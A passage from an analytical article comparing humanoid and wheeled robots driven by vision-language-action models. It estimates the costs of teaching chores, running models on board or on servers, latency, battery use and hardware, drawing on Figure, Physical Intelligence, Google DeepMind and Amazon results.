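Both models in Figure's comparison controlled the same type of humanoid, so the result is strong evidence that recordings of people can help a humanoid, but it doesn't show whether they help a humanoid more than another robot. To test that, Figure would have to repeat the experiment with a two-armed robot on wheels. The human shape would be a great advantage in learning if Index raised the wheeled robot's success rate from 8% to only 20%, but would hardly matter if the wheeled robot matched the humanoid's 56%.

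Some evidence suggests that other robots would benefit too. Physical Intelligence, whose robots have simple grippers, examined its model's internal representations of recordings of people and robots. With little earlier training, the model represented the two differently. After training on more varied robot data, it represented them similarly and performed better on tasks that only people had demonstrated. This suggests that a model can learn to overcome some of the difference between a human hand and a gripper, though it may need a lot of robot data.

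Figure also argues that wheeled robots need open floor to drive and turn, while people's homes are cramped and cluttered. To make a bed, for example, a robot has to get to the far side, often through a narrow gap beside a wall. A wheeled robot with the right wheels can move sideways too, but its base has to be broad enough to keep it from tipping over when its arms reach out. Legs may therefore help in small bedrooms even where there are no stairs. Figure could measure this by counting how many of its 30 homes a wheeled robot of the same height could get around in.

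### What it costs to teach a new chore

With end-to-end control, a company adds a new chore mainly by collecting data instead of writing code. The people who demonstrate the chore don't need to know how to program. Figure hasn't published what adding a chore costs, but a rough estimate is possible.

The hypothetical robot in the cost comparison costs $37.60 an hour when a person operates it full-time. At that rate, the 500 hours of demonstrations Figure used for the whole of the original Helix would cost about $19,000. Physical Intelligence needed nine hours or less for most of its tasks, which would cost under $340 per task. A programmer at $100 an hour would cost $19,000 after less than five weeks, and might not have a working towel-folding program by then. These figures leave out the cost of computing and of the engineers who run the training.

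The saving is much larger if the robot can use what it learns in every home. If it needed 50 hours of demonstrations per chore in each new home, teaching it 20 chores would cost almost $38,000 per home, nearly twice the price of a NEO. If it instead needed 500 hours per chore, but only once, 20 chores would cost $376,000 in total, or less than $38 per home across 10,000 homes. So a 56% success rate in 30 unfamiliar homes may be worth more to Figure than a perfect run in one kitchen.

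Human recordings are cheaper per hour than teleoperation, but Figure needs far more of them. It had paid contributors $15 million for the first 16 million videos, or about 94 cents each. If uploads had arrived at 43,200 hours a day for the whole four months, the cost would be just under $3 an hour. Uploads were probably slower at first, which would make the true cost higher, and higher still per hour of video that survives filtering. At perhaps $3 to $10 an hour, human video costs between a twelfth and a quarter as much as teleoperation.

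Figure says it is on course for 100 times as much data and plans to spend more than $1 billion on data and computing over twelve months. At the price it has paid so far, that much data would cost $1.5 billion before any computing, so it will probably have to pay less per video. 极客公园 also reports an initial commitment of $3.5 billion for computing power, starting in the second half of 2027. Figure had made just over 350 of its current robots by September 2026, so $1 billion comes to nearly $3 million per robot. Adding new chores cheaply therefore depends on a very expensive shared model, and Figure can cover its cost only by spreading it over a large number of robots.

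Testing also costs more as the number of chores grows. To be reasonably confident that a robot succeeds 99% of the time, a company needs about 300 trials in a row without a failure. For 99.9%, it needs about 3,000. If each trial takes five minutes, as the towels did, 3,000 trials take 250 hours and cost about $9,400 with a person watching. Every new version of the model could make the robot worse at a chore it could already do, so the company should repeat the tests with each update. With 20 chores, that would cost $188,000 per version. After a few updates, the company would have spent more on testing the robot than on teaching it.

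## Running the model on the robot or on a server

A company can spread the cost of training and testing a model over all its robots, but each robot also needs a computer to run the model while the robot works. That computer can be on board or a server that the robot shares with others over a network. The choice affects how quickly the robot reacts, how long its battery lasts and how large its model can be.

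### One control cycle

A robot with a VLA takes pictures, runs the model once, carries out the movements the model outputs, and then starts again. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan et al., 2026) timed the stages of this cycle for 18 openly available models. The table gives its results for π0.5, a Physical Intelligence model with about 4 billion parameters, on the Jetson AGX Thor, an NVIDIA robot computer.

| Stage | What happens | Time |
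|---|---|---|
| Prepare the input | Software resizes the images and turns the instruction into numbers | 3 ms |
| Encode the images | A vision network summarises the contents of each image | 163 ms |
| Process the instruction | A language model combines the instruction with the image summaries | 69 ms |
| Generate actions | A smaller network works out the next 50 movements | 168 ms |
| Move | The robot carries out the movements, at 20 a second | 2.5 seconds |

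π0.5 generates actions by starting with random values for all 50 movements and refining them together in about ten steps of 15 ms each. The result is an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements that a model produces in one calculation.

Chunks let a slow model control a fast robot. If a chunk contains 20 movements and the robot carries out 50 a second, the chunk lasts 0.4 seconds. A model that needs 0.1 seconds to produce a chunk can start on the next one when the current one has 0.1 seconds left. The robot then moves without pausing, even though the model runs only 2.5 times a second.

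The robot does react late, however. If someone moves a cup just after the robot has taken a picture, the change won't appear until the next picture, and the robot can't respond until the model has processed it:

Longest reaction time = D + T

D is how long a chunk lasts and T is how long the calculation takes, so the longest reaction time here is 0.5 seconds. If the calculation took 0.4 seconds, as it does for π0.5 on the Thor, the longest reaction time would be 0.8 seconds, and a hand moving at half a metre per second would travel 40 cm in that time. If the calculation takes longer than the chunk lasts, the robot runs out of movements and has to stop.

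A robot can react sooner by running the model continuously and dropping the rest of the old chunk whenever a new one is ready. The longest reaction time is then 2T, or 0.2 seconds for the faster model. But this requires more computation, and the old and new movements may not join smoothly.

### Why some models are slower than others

On the Thor, the fastest of the 18 models took 77 ms per call (one run of the model), and the slowest took 6.3 seconds.

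| Model | Parameters | How it generates a chunk | Time per call | Time per movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 0.9 billion | Repeated refinement | 77 ms | 3 ms |
| GR00T N1.7 | 3.1 billion | Repeated refinement | 119 ms | 7 ms |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7.7 billion | All at once | 250 ms | 31 ms |
| π0.5 | 4.1 billion | Repeated refinement | 405 ms | 8 ms |
| VLA-0 | 3.8 billion | One piece at a time | 6,293 ms | 787 ms |

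Xu and colleagues used settings from a simulator that carries out 20 movements a second, so a model keeps up if it takes less than 50 ms per movement. They tested 19 configurations, counting two versions of one model separately. Ten kept up on the Thor, and nine on a computer with an AMD chip.

Model size, measured in parameters, explained at most 15% of the variation in delay. VLA-0 is only slightly larger than GR00T N1.7 but takes 53 times as long, because it writes its movements as 208 pieces of text and needs a full pass through its language model for each one. Models that reason in words before acting are slow for the same reason. In *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a small model that ran more slowly than π0, the predecessor of π0.5, because it refined its movements 100 times and π0 only four. A robot maker that needs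 a faster model should therefore look first for one with fewer steps.

Better software can also make the model run much faster. On a slightly lighter workload, π0.5 initially took 318 ms on the Thor. Compiling the whole model into one program cut this to 128 ms, and a specialised program that merges many small operations cut it to 73 ms. Storing most of the parameters less precisely, some in only four bits each, brought it down to 44 ms. With the model running continuously, the robot's longest reaction time would fall from 0.64 seconds to 0.09.

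Only π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 could use all of these improvements, and only on the Thor. The changes can also alter what the robot does. Compiling π0.5 sometimes flipped a gripper command, so the robot would close its gripper when it should open it, or the reverse. A company that speeds up a model should retest its success rate before relying on it.

Memory speed limits how far such improvements can go. The chip has to reread the action network's parameters from memory at every refinement step. In the fastest version of π0.5 these take up 322 MB, and the Thor can read 273 GB a second, so each step takes at least 1.2 ms, however quickly the chip calculates. In practice it takes 1.9 ms.

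The same limit applies to model size. One of Amazon's models has 62 billion parameters, which at two bytes each would take up 124 GB of the Thor's 128 GB of memory. If the chip had to read all of them for each call, the reading alone would take 0.45 seconds. Four-bit parameters would cut this to 0.11 seconds, but a model that generates its movements one piece at a time would have to repeat the reading for every piece.

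### What the model takes from the battery

A VLA usually sends the camera images and the instruction through one large language model at every call, even if the instruction hasn't changed. *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DEM, a smaller model that processes the images and the instruction separately. DEM processes the instruction once and stores the result, so later calls process only new images. It also generates the whole chunk of actions in a single step.

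| Model | Success on 18 simulated kitchen tasks | Success on three real assembly tasks | Time per call | Energy per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 56.9% | 68.0% | 52 ms | 13.7 J |
| π0.5 | 54.6% | 63.3% | 103 ms | 31.7 J |
| DEM | 55.6% | 66.0% | 6 ms | 2.07 J |

The differences in success are too small to rank the models, but DEM uses about a fifteenth of the energy of π0.5. When Sun and colleagues made DEM generate actions in ten steps instead of one, it used much more energy (8.5 J per call) and succeeded about as often.

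However, every task in this comparison also appeared in the training data. Sun and colleagues point out that a large model's broader training may help with unfamiliar objects and requests, but they didn't test this. DEM suits a robot that repeats a few known jobs. A home robot that has to do many different uncommon tasks may still need the larger model.

A home robot with an 842 Wh battery that lasts four hours draws about 210 W on average. Running π0.5 five times a second at 31.7 J per call would use 158 W of that, leaving only 52 W for the motors, cameras and everything else. DEM would use about 10 W. If everything else needs 200 W, the robot can work for four hours with DEM but only about 2 hours 20 minutes with π0.5.

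Sun and colleagues measured these energies on a workstation graphics processor, so a robot's own computer could give quite different results. The Thor draws at most 130 W. The fastest version of π0.5 takes 44 ms per call, so each call uses at most 5.8 J. At five calls a second, that is at most 29 W, plus whatever the chip draws between calls. The same battery would then last up to about 3 hours 40 minutes. Better software could recover most of the working time that seemed to be lost with the larger model.

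Zhou and colleagues compared five processors running π0, using a power meter to measure energy. The prices are those they gave in April 2026.

| Processor | Price | Time per call | Energy compared with the Thor |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA RTX 4090 | $3,500 | 102 ms | 1.9 times |
| NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor | $3,400 | 246 ms | 1 |
| Intel Arc B60 Pro | $599 | 307 ms | 5.0 times |
| Huawei Ascend 310P | $1,030 | 818 ms | 2.0 times |
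| NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin | $1,999 | 921 ms | 1.5 times |

The Orin is an older and cheaper robot computer than the Thor, but it uses more energy because it takes almost four times as long. The Intel card is nearly as fast as the Thor at less than a fifth of the price, but it has to be installed in a computer and uses five times the energy. That makes it a poor choice for a humanoid, which has to balance while carrying its battery. It could make sense for an arm plugged into the wall or a wheeled robot with a large battery in its base.

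### Sharing the work with a server

Running the model on a server saves the robot the energy of computing, but the robot still uses energy to send its camera images. *VLA-ULAP* (Cao, Oi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of tens of milliseconds and hundreds of millijoules to send one image over Wi-Fi. At 0.3 J per image, a robot with two cameras that calls the server five times a second would use 3 W. That is much less than π0.5 would use on board, but only 7 W less than DEM would, so a server saves little battery power if the model is small enough.

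A few late replies can cause trouble even when the network's average delay is short. If one reply in 100 is late, a robot that makes five calls a second gets a late one every 20 seconds on average. Long action chunks can cover some of these gaps, but they make the robot slower to react. A busy server causes similar delays when several robots call at once.

*EcoVLA* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2026) divides each call to the model between the robot and a nearby server. A model with three stages, each of which can run in either place, has 2³ = 8 possible arrangements. EcoVLA estimates the time and energy each arrangement would take, discards those that are too slow and picks the one that uses the least energy. It repeats the choice as the network and the server's workload change.

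At 20 movements a second, this produced up to 236% more movements per joule than fixed ways of dividing the work. But the software counts the server's energy as well as the robot's. A joule from a battery is worth far more to the owner than a joule from a wall socket, so the best arrangement by this measure may not keep the robot working longest.

Cao and colleagues alternate between two complete models instead. A large VLA on a server produces one chunk of actions, then a model with 7.4 million parameters on the robot may produce the next few from new camera images, the robot's position and its recent movements. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small robot computer, two copies of the small model working together took 21 ms and used 0.122 J per prediction. GR00T N1.7 took 289 ms and used 40.5 J on an older workstation processor.

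The team tested the method on a small physical robot arm that put a ping-pong ball in a bowl and a glue stick in a cup. With the tiny model making about three quarters of the decisions, the arm needed 70% to 72% fewer server calls per success. It succeeded in 96% of trials when the objects were in familiar positions. When they were in new positions, it succeeded in 88% of trials with the ball and 100% with the glue stick. These results were no worse than those of GR00T alone. The tiny model ran on a Mac in these trials, and the team measured its speed and energy use on the Jetson separately.

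Fast reactions can matter more than a better model when things move. In two simulated tasks with realistic delays, alternating between the models raised the success rate by 11 and 15.5 percentage points over π0.5 alone, with about half as many calls to the large model. But faster reactions may not help with every job. When Sun and colleagues made DEM replan at every movement instead of every eight, its success rate fell from 55.6% to 50.6%, though they also shortened the chunks, so either change could be responsible.

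The tiny model needs training for the tasks it helps with. Cao and colleagues used 80 demonstrations for each of the two real tasks, and training on a few hundred demonstrations takes minutes. They also trained one tiny model for 24 simulated kitchen tasks, where it kept 98.5% of the original success rate while removing about half of the server calls. A home robot would need the tiny model to work across many more tasks.

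### Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device

In June 2025, Google DeepMind introduced a VLA that runs entirely on a robot. *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices* (Parada, 2025) describes two-armed robots using it to unzip bags and fold clothes. The company trained it on one kind of robot, a pair of arms called ALOHA, then adapted it to another pair of arms and to Apptronik's Apollo humanoid.

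Developers could teach Google DeepMind's on-device model a new task with 50 to 100 demonstrations. Google DeepMind tested this on seven tasks, including zipping a lunch box, drawing a card and pouring salad dressing. The model succeeded about 68% of the time, compared with 80% for the flagship Gemini Robotics model and 53% for the best earlier on-device model. Maginative's *Google Announces On-Device Gemini Robotics Model* calls the flagship cloud-based, but Ars Technica's *Google’s new robotics AI can run without the cloud* explains that it was a hybrid, with a local model for quick movements and a server for complex reasoning.

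Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* says the on-device model "performed similarly" to the flagship at following instructions and handling unfamiliar situations. In some of those tests, the two scored almost the same. But on the seven adapted tasks, the on-device model failed 32% of the time and the flagship 20%. This 12-point gap matters more to a customer than it might seem, because someone would have to deal with 60% more failures.

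A successor, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, followed in July 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that the model can adapt to a new type of two-armed robot within a few hours, usually with fewer than 200 examples. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) compares it with the first version on two robots absent from both versions' main training. The ranges show how success rose with more hours of data per task.

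| Robot | First version | On-Device 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SO101, a small arm | 0% to 6.7% | 6.7% to 53.3% |
| Dexmate | 13.3% to 33.3% | 24.4% to 75.6% |

This is a big improvement in how well the model adapts to a new body. It also weakens the case for building every robot in human form, because a customer with another kind of two-armed robot may need only a few hours of data to use the same model. But a robot that fails a quarter of the time isn't ready for most paid work.

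On-Device 2, which is available only to selected testers, is also less suitable for humanoids than for simpler robots. Google DeepMind lists robots with many joints and unfamiliar tasks as the model's main weaknesses, and says it is not yet designed to control a whole moving body. The company offers the larger Gemini Robotics 2 for whole-body control. That model can make an Apollo 2 walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it on a shelf. InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) lists faster learning among the aims of version 2.5, the update that Mercedes-Benz tested.

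### What learning saves and what on-board computing costs

Whether the model runs on the robot or on a server, end-to-end learning lowers the cost of integrating each new task, because a few hours of demonstrations can replace weeks of programming. This saves money only if the robot becomes reliable enough to use, and On-Device 2 reached just 75.6% on the better of the two new robots.

Running the model on board saves money in other ways. The robot can work where the signal is poor, its response times are easier to predict, and a site may need less network equipment. BMW improved its 5G coverage for its humanoids, for example. In return, every robot needs a processor powerful enough for the model, whereas a server's processor can serve one robot while another is idle. The cost of a shared server is roughly:

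Server cost per robot = S × c × T × u / q

S is the price of the server, c is the number of calls a working robot makes each second, T is the server time per call in seconds, and u is the share of robots working at the busiest time. The owner is willing to use only a share q of the server's capacity, because robots have to wait when the server is nearly full.

The table assumes a $5,000 server built around an RTX 4090 that takes 0.102 seconds to run π0 and is used at up to half its capacity. The alternative is a $3,400 Thor in each robot. At the busiest time, one in six robots in the home fleet is working.

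| Fleet | Calls a second per working robot | Robots per server | Server cost per robot | On-board cost per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, all working at once | 1 | 4.9 | $1,020 | $3,400 |
| Warehouse, all working at once | 4 | 1.2 | $4,090 | $3,400 |
| Homes, one in six working | 1 | 29 | $170 | $3,400 |
| Homes, one in six working | 4 | 7.3 | $680 | $3,400 |

Running the model on a server is cheaper until the fleet averages about 3.3 calls a second per robot at its busiest time. Electricity hardly changes this, because one call a second, at 31.7 J per call, costs about half a cent an hour at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. A mobile connection matters more, since $20 a month adds $1,200 over five years, but most homes and warehouses already have Wi-Fi.

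Sharing servers saves the most in homes because home robots are usually idle. For 10,000 home robots calling the model once a second, servers would cost $1.7 million and on-board computers $34 million. The difference is large for a company like 1X, but $34 million is less than seven months of operators' wages if each robot needs 25 hours of remote help a month. On-board computers would be worth their price if they reduced the need for operators even moderately.

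The computer is a minor expense for a busy warehouse robot. Over 20,000 working hours, a Thor costs 17 cents an hour, compared with $10.60 for the whole hypothetical robot. The server in the first row of the table saves $2,380 per robot. But if the network or server is down 1% of the time, a robot that costs $7.50 an hour to buy and maintain stands idle for 200 hours, which wastes $1,500, and at 1.6% downtime the loss exceeds the saving.

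A higher success rate is worth more than either kind of saving. If the hypothetical robot succeeds 96% of the time instead of 95%, and each failure costs $1, the cost per completed task falls by 1.3 cents. Sharing a server saves only 0.2 cents per task. A warehouse should therefore choose whichever arrangement gives the higher success rate. That could be a server if the job needs a model too large to fit on board, or an on-board computer if network delays cause mistakes.

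In homes, privacy is often a stronger reason than cost to run the model on board, because the robot can move without sending out camera images. The maker may still collect them, though. NEO's main model runs on board, but 1X also wants recordings from homes for training.

A server can also be on site. A warehouse can put one in a back room, which keeps the robots' camera images in the building and avoids the internet. A family could do the same with a computer in a cupboard, and the robot's battery wouldn't have to power the computation. But a family with only one robot would get none of the savings from sharing a server between robots.

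### Fast control on board, slow planning on a server

A robot can also combine an on-board model with one on a server, in layers similar to those of Figure's Helix. The on-board model controls the arms several times a second, and a larger model on the server chooses the next step every few seconds. A late reply from the server then matters much less, because the robot can finish putting away one cup while it waits for its next instruction.

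Google DeepMind sells a model for the slower job. Hansen and Xu (2026) say in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it helps robots understand video, organise tasks and work with other robots. It can plan tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, while a VLA carries out each step. Developers can use it on Google's servers through Google AI Studio, so they could combine it with an on-board VLA.

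This arrangement doesn't necessarily save money. Suppose the planner needs one second on the $5,000 server every five seconds. By the same formula, the server costs $2,000 per robot in the warehouse and about $330 in homes. If the on-board controller is small enough to run on a $1,999 Orin, the total computing cost is about $2,330 for a home robot, which is less than a Thor, and about $4,000 for a warehouse robot, which is more. The main reason to divide the work this way is to use a larger planner without slowing down the robot's movements.

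Planning could also move on board, because a robot doesn't need a new plan for every picture. In *On-Device Robotic Planning*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran compact models on a Jetson Orin NX, a computer with 16 GB of memory. Their software first checks whether anything relevant to the task has changed, ignoring the parts of the picture that show the robot itself. If so, it quickly checks whether the current plan still makes sense. The model reasons through the situation again only if neither check settles what to do.

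Compared with reasoning at regular intervals, this made the robot about 15 times faster and reduced accuracy by 3.73%. The robot also detected failures 2.2 times as quickly when handling objects. The speedup would be smaller in a busy kitchen, where people keep moving things, so the robot has to reconsider its plan more often.

Emergency stops should be handled on board, wherever the model runs. Gemini Robotics ER 2 can detect a person coming too close and stop the robot safely, but if it runs on a server, the warning has to cross the network first. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 80 cm during a half-second delay, and if the connection is lost, the warning won't arrive. Google DeepMind recommends separate low-level controllers for avoiding collisions and keeping balance, along with safety mechanisms built into the hardware.

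## The same kind of model on robots that are not humanoid

π0.5, one of the models whose speed and energy use researchers compared, comes from a company whose robots have no legs. Humanoid makers tend to present better models as the missing piece that will make their machines useful. But if the same model can also control a pair of arms on a table or on wheels, better software helps the humanoid's cheaper rivals too.

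### π0.5: cleaning unfamiliar homes on wheels

Physical Intelligence tested a VLA in unfamiliar homes 17 months before Figure did. Its paper *π0.5* (2025) describes mobile manipulators that put away dishes, made beds and cleared bedroom floors in homes that were not in the training data. The model first generates the next step in words, such as "pick up the pillow", then produces one second of movement.

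Only about 400 hours of the training data came from wheeled robots like those in the test. Other recordings came from different robots, including stationary arms, and the company added images and text from the web. It retrained the model without each source in turn to find out what that source contributed. The success rates are averages over the parts of a task, such as the share of objects put in the right place.

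| Data left out of training | Cleaning tasks | Putting named, unfamiliar objects in a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 94% |
| Web images and text | 82% | 74% |
| General collection from other robots | 67% | 49% |
| Stationary robots in many other homes | 57% | 31% |

The wheeled robot did far worse without data from stationary arms, even though those arms never move around a home. Much of the skill the robot needs, such as how to hold a plate by its edge, evidently carries over between bodies. The difference in the last row partly reflects the variety of homes those arms worked in, so it overstates the effect of sharing data between bodies. The row above it is better evidence, because that data came from less varied places and still made a difference of 16 points in cleaning and 45 with the drawer.

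If the robot put away each toy with a probability equal to its 83% average, it would clear a floor of 14 toys only 7% of the time. Figure's humanoid cleared its living rooms 40% of the time, but this difference is weak evidence about which body is better for the chore, since Figure's model is much newer and learned from far more data.

The two tests did give similar results in unfamiliar homes. Physical Intelligence found that after training in about 100 different places, its model did almost as well as one that had also trained in the test homes. Figure's Helix 2.5 likewise matched an older model that had trained where it was tested. For both wheeled and legged robots, the main difficulty now seems to be doing chores reliably, even in familiar homes.

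### π0.7: prompts that describe how to do the job

Physical Intelligence's next big step, π0.7, followed in April 2026. It can learn from poor demonstrations as well as good ones, which is harder than it sounds. If half the operators pick up a shirt by the left sleeve and half by the right, a model that averages them may reach for the middle. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, avoid this by attaching a detailed prompt to each recording. Training then looks for the model π that maximises:

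average of log π(a | o, C)

Here a is the next chunk of movements, o is what the robot has recently seen and its joint positions, and C is the prompt. The model learns which movements usually follow a given situation and prompt.

The prompt starts with the whole task and the next step, for example "clean the kitchen" and "open the fridge door". It can also include subgoal images, which show what each camera should see a little later if the step goes well. Labels give the length of the recording, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. These labels let the model learn from clumsy attempts without copying their faults, because the prompt specifies a fast, high-quality attempt when the robot is in use. Training randomly leaves out parts of the prompt, so the robot can also work without them.

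Subgoal images could matter a great deal for the argument about shape. A second model, trained on web images and videos of people, generates them from the robot's current view. An open fridge door looks much the same whether a hand or a gripper opened it, so these images are one way for human video to help a robot without human hands. The images still depend partly on the robot's body, since those for the wrist cameras also show where the gripper should be.

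All this needs more computing power than π0.5 does. The main model has about 5 billion parameters, another model of the same design chooses the steps, and the image generator is based on a 14-billion-parameter model. At two bytes per parameter, the three would need about 48 GB of memory. That fits on a Jetson Thor, but generating images takes time and energy that a battery-powered robot may not have to spare.

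Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 can make espresso, fold laundry, fold boxes and peel vegetables without extra training for each job. On some of these jobs, it matches models that the company had specialised through reinforcement learning (practice with rewards for success). Figure, by contrast, made a separate version of Helix 2.5 for each of its three chores. A single version is easier to maintain, whatever the robot's shape.

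A person can also teach π0.7 by talking. Someone coached a robot through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, one instruction at a time. The company can then use those instructions to train the model that chooses the steps, so the robot can do the job without a coach. This could be much cheaper than teleoperation, because the coach needs no headset or controls and the same instructions would apply to a robot of any shape.

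The strongest evidence for transfer between bodies is that π0.7 folded a T-shirt with a robot for which it had no laundry examples, and did as well as expert operators on their first attempts at teleoperating the same robot. The comparison slightly favors the model, because even experts need time to get used to an unfamiliar robot. Matching the operators also wouldn't make the model useful to a laundry if, for example, they spoiled one shirt in four. Neither robot in the experiment had to balance, so the result doesn't show that skills transfer equally well between wheels and legs.

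### Gemini Robotics 2: one model with and without legs

humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that Google DeepMind used the same trained model, Gemini Robotics 2, on the walking Apollo 2 with two kinds of hands and on the Franka Duo, a pair of arms with two-finger grippers. This provides some evidence on whether such a model needs a robot with legs.

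| Robot | Job | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 with Inspire hands | Picking things up from a shelf | 76% |
| | Picking things up from a table | 68% |
| | Picking things up from the floor | 46% |
| Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| | Four other jobs, including screwing in a bulb and tying a bin bag | 32% to 44% |
| Franka Duo with grippers | Inserting parts precisely | 90% |
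| | Collecting various tools into kits | 79% |
| | General picking and placing | 74% |

humanoid.guide sees a widening gap between reliable grippers and fragile humanlike hands. The figures can't support that, because the robots did different jobs and tying a bag is harder than moving a block. The closest match is picking things up from a table, where Apollo's 68% compares with 74% for general picking and placing on the Franka. Different objects could easily account for six points.

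Apollo's result on the floor is more informative. Picking things up from the floor is a good reason to give a robot more than a pair of fixed arms, but Apollo did worse at it than in its other two picking tests. A humanoid has to crouch or bend without losing its balance, while a wheeled robot can lower its arms on a lift. Parada also concedes that the robots still need to move faster, and slow movement costs a warehouse money even when the robot succeeds.

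Google DeepMind presents Gemini Robotics 2.5, the latest version, as a model for any robot from a table-top arm to a full humanoid. Hansen and Xu write that no single robot fits every task, and that a wheeled machine excels indoors while a humanoid may excel on uneven ground. They also used Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planning model, to direct Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot as it fetched a bag of popcorn. Like Figure, which has a reason to favour one body, Google DeepMind has a commercial interest here, because a company that sells models benefits from supporting as many bodies as possible.

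The planning model can also coordinate Apollo and the Franka on one task. If that becomes routine, a site with a few steps could buy one walking robot for the upper level and cheaper robots without legs for everything else.

### Amazon and the makers of models for many hands

It is even less clear what kind of body Amazon's new robot model is for. Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (2026) describes FAR-1, which has 62 billion parameters, as a base on which developers can build robot software. It can use camera images to mark which pixels belong to each object, estimate how far away everything is, and predict what the scene will look like next. Robot makers have often needed a separate model for each of these tasks.

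FAR-1 scored 58.1 on one test of outlining objects named in words, against 54.1 for SAM 3, Meta's specialised model. It also beat the vision models that several existing robot controllers are built on, including on questions about handling objects and navigating a room. Better perception, such as a more accurate estimate of the distance to a box, is as useful to an arm on wheels as to a humanoid.

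FAR-1 divides most of its network into "experts" and uses only some of them for each answer. It can produce a 34-token answer (tokens are the small units in which such models write) less than 200 milliseconds after receiving a new picture, which is fast enough to guide a robot several times a second. However, all the experts must be held in memory and would almost fill a Thor's, so a server shared by many robots suits a model of this size better.

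Amazon's Blue Jay shows why a company might want software it can keep using after it retires the machine the software first ran on. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay as a warehouse system that coordinates several robotic arms. According to an update four months later, Amazon no longer used Blue Jay in its operations but would keep using the underlying technology. Specialised machines can fail too, and Amazon probably lost whatever it spent on parts that fit only Blue Jay. This is a fair argument for general-purpose hardware, though a pair of arms on a standard wheeled base would also have been easier to reuse than Blue Jay.

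Other companies are trying to make even the hand interchangeable. The robotics company Generalist says its GEN-1 model supports a broad range of hands and grippers, and that the newer GEN-1.5 can learn a task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration. If this works outside the company's own tests, a customer could change a robot's gripper between jobs without paying to retrain it. A five-fingered hand designed to handle every object would then have to compete with a set of cheap grippers.

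### Sunday's Memo: a home robot on wheels

Sunday Robotics, whose chief executive criticised Figure's results, is developing a home robot called Memo. Its two arms are mounted on a torso that moves up and down a column. It rolls on a broad base, so it won't fall over if its battery runs out, but it can't climb stairs. When Sunday introduced Memo in November 2025, it planned to start with trials in a small number of homes, so Memo has an even shorter record in homes than similar robots have in factories.

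Sunday's best evidence is its robot's 99.1% success rate at folding clothes. That is only one chore, and a robot can do it while standing still, so the result is a good reason to buy a pair of robot arms but gives little reason to put them on a wheeled base.

Whether a family should pay extra for legs depends mainly on how much of the robot's work is upstairs. The couple in the NEO example gained $5,600 a year from a robot that succeeded 95% of the time. If 40% of that work is upstairs and a wheeled robot has to stay on the ground floor, legs are worth $2,240 a year. NEO costs about $6,000 a year to buy and maintain. An equally reliable wheeled robot that lasted as long, with upkeep at the same share of its price, would be the better deal at any price below about $12,500. In a flat on one level, the wheeled robot would only have to cost less than NEO.

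A family could also buy a second wheeled robot for upstairs, so it should not pay more for legs than that robot would cost. But someone would still have to carry the laundry basket up, the sort of chore people hope a robot will take over.

### What legs have to earn

In general, legs are worth buying when:

V > K₁ − K₂

When each body needed its own software, a buyer might have chosen a humanoid because it had the best model. That reason no longer applies if the same model also runs on wheeled robots. The advantage of legs then depends on the yearly value of the work that only a legged robot can reach, because of stairs, steps, gaps too narrow for a wheeled base and perhaps rough ground.

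The hypothetical robot in the cost comparison shows how large V has to be at a workplace. It costs $100,000 including integration and completes a task for $0.24 if it succeeds 95% of the time and each failure costs $1. A wheeled version that costs $60,000 and needs proportionally less upkeep would complete a task for $0.19 with the same model, speed and success rate.

Suppose a person does the tasks that the wheeled robot can't reach, for $0.33 each. This costs the same as using a legged robot when 36% of the tasks are out of the wheeled robot's reach. Below that share, the wheeled robot with human help is the cheaper choice. This assumes that the wheeled robot has enough other work to stay busy and that a worker is nearby. At an unstaffed site, sending someone to climb a ladder could cost far more than $0.33, so legs might pay for themselves with only a few jobs. For this reason, legs suit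 inspection better than moving totes.

Legs can also lower the success rate, which affects the cost per task more than the price of the legs does. If having to balance while working lowers the humanoid's success rate from 95% to 90%, each task costs $0.31. That 7-cent increase is larger than the 5 cents per task the buyer would save by choosing the $60,000 body. The problem may be worse for on-board models than for large ones, since On-Device 2 is weak at controlling robots with many joints. Google DeepMind has tested it mainly on stationary two-armed robots, so wheeled robots are also outside its present scope. But a wheeled base can use ordinary navigation software, while a humanoid also needs a way to stay balanced the whole time it works.

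### Human hands and mass production

Supporters of humanoids can use the same calculation. A humanoid that costs $40,000 more would still match the wheeled robot's $0.19 if its shape helped it learn so much better from recordings of people that its success rate rose from 95% to 99.2%. Figure has bet heavily on this advantage with Index, and the bet is reasonable as long as nobody knows how much a human shape helps.

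But the advantage, if it exists, probably comes from the arms, hands and cameras, and a company could put all of these on a wheeled base. Camera position is especially important for some models. AWS describes "world action models", such as NVIDIA's DreamZero, which predict the next picture from a robot's cameras as well as its next movements, and suggests that this makes handling objects steadier. A robot with cameras on its head and both hands gets a prediction for each camera. Whether the robot stands on feet or a wheeled base makes little difference to those pictures, provided the cameras are at the same height.

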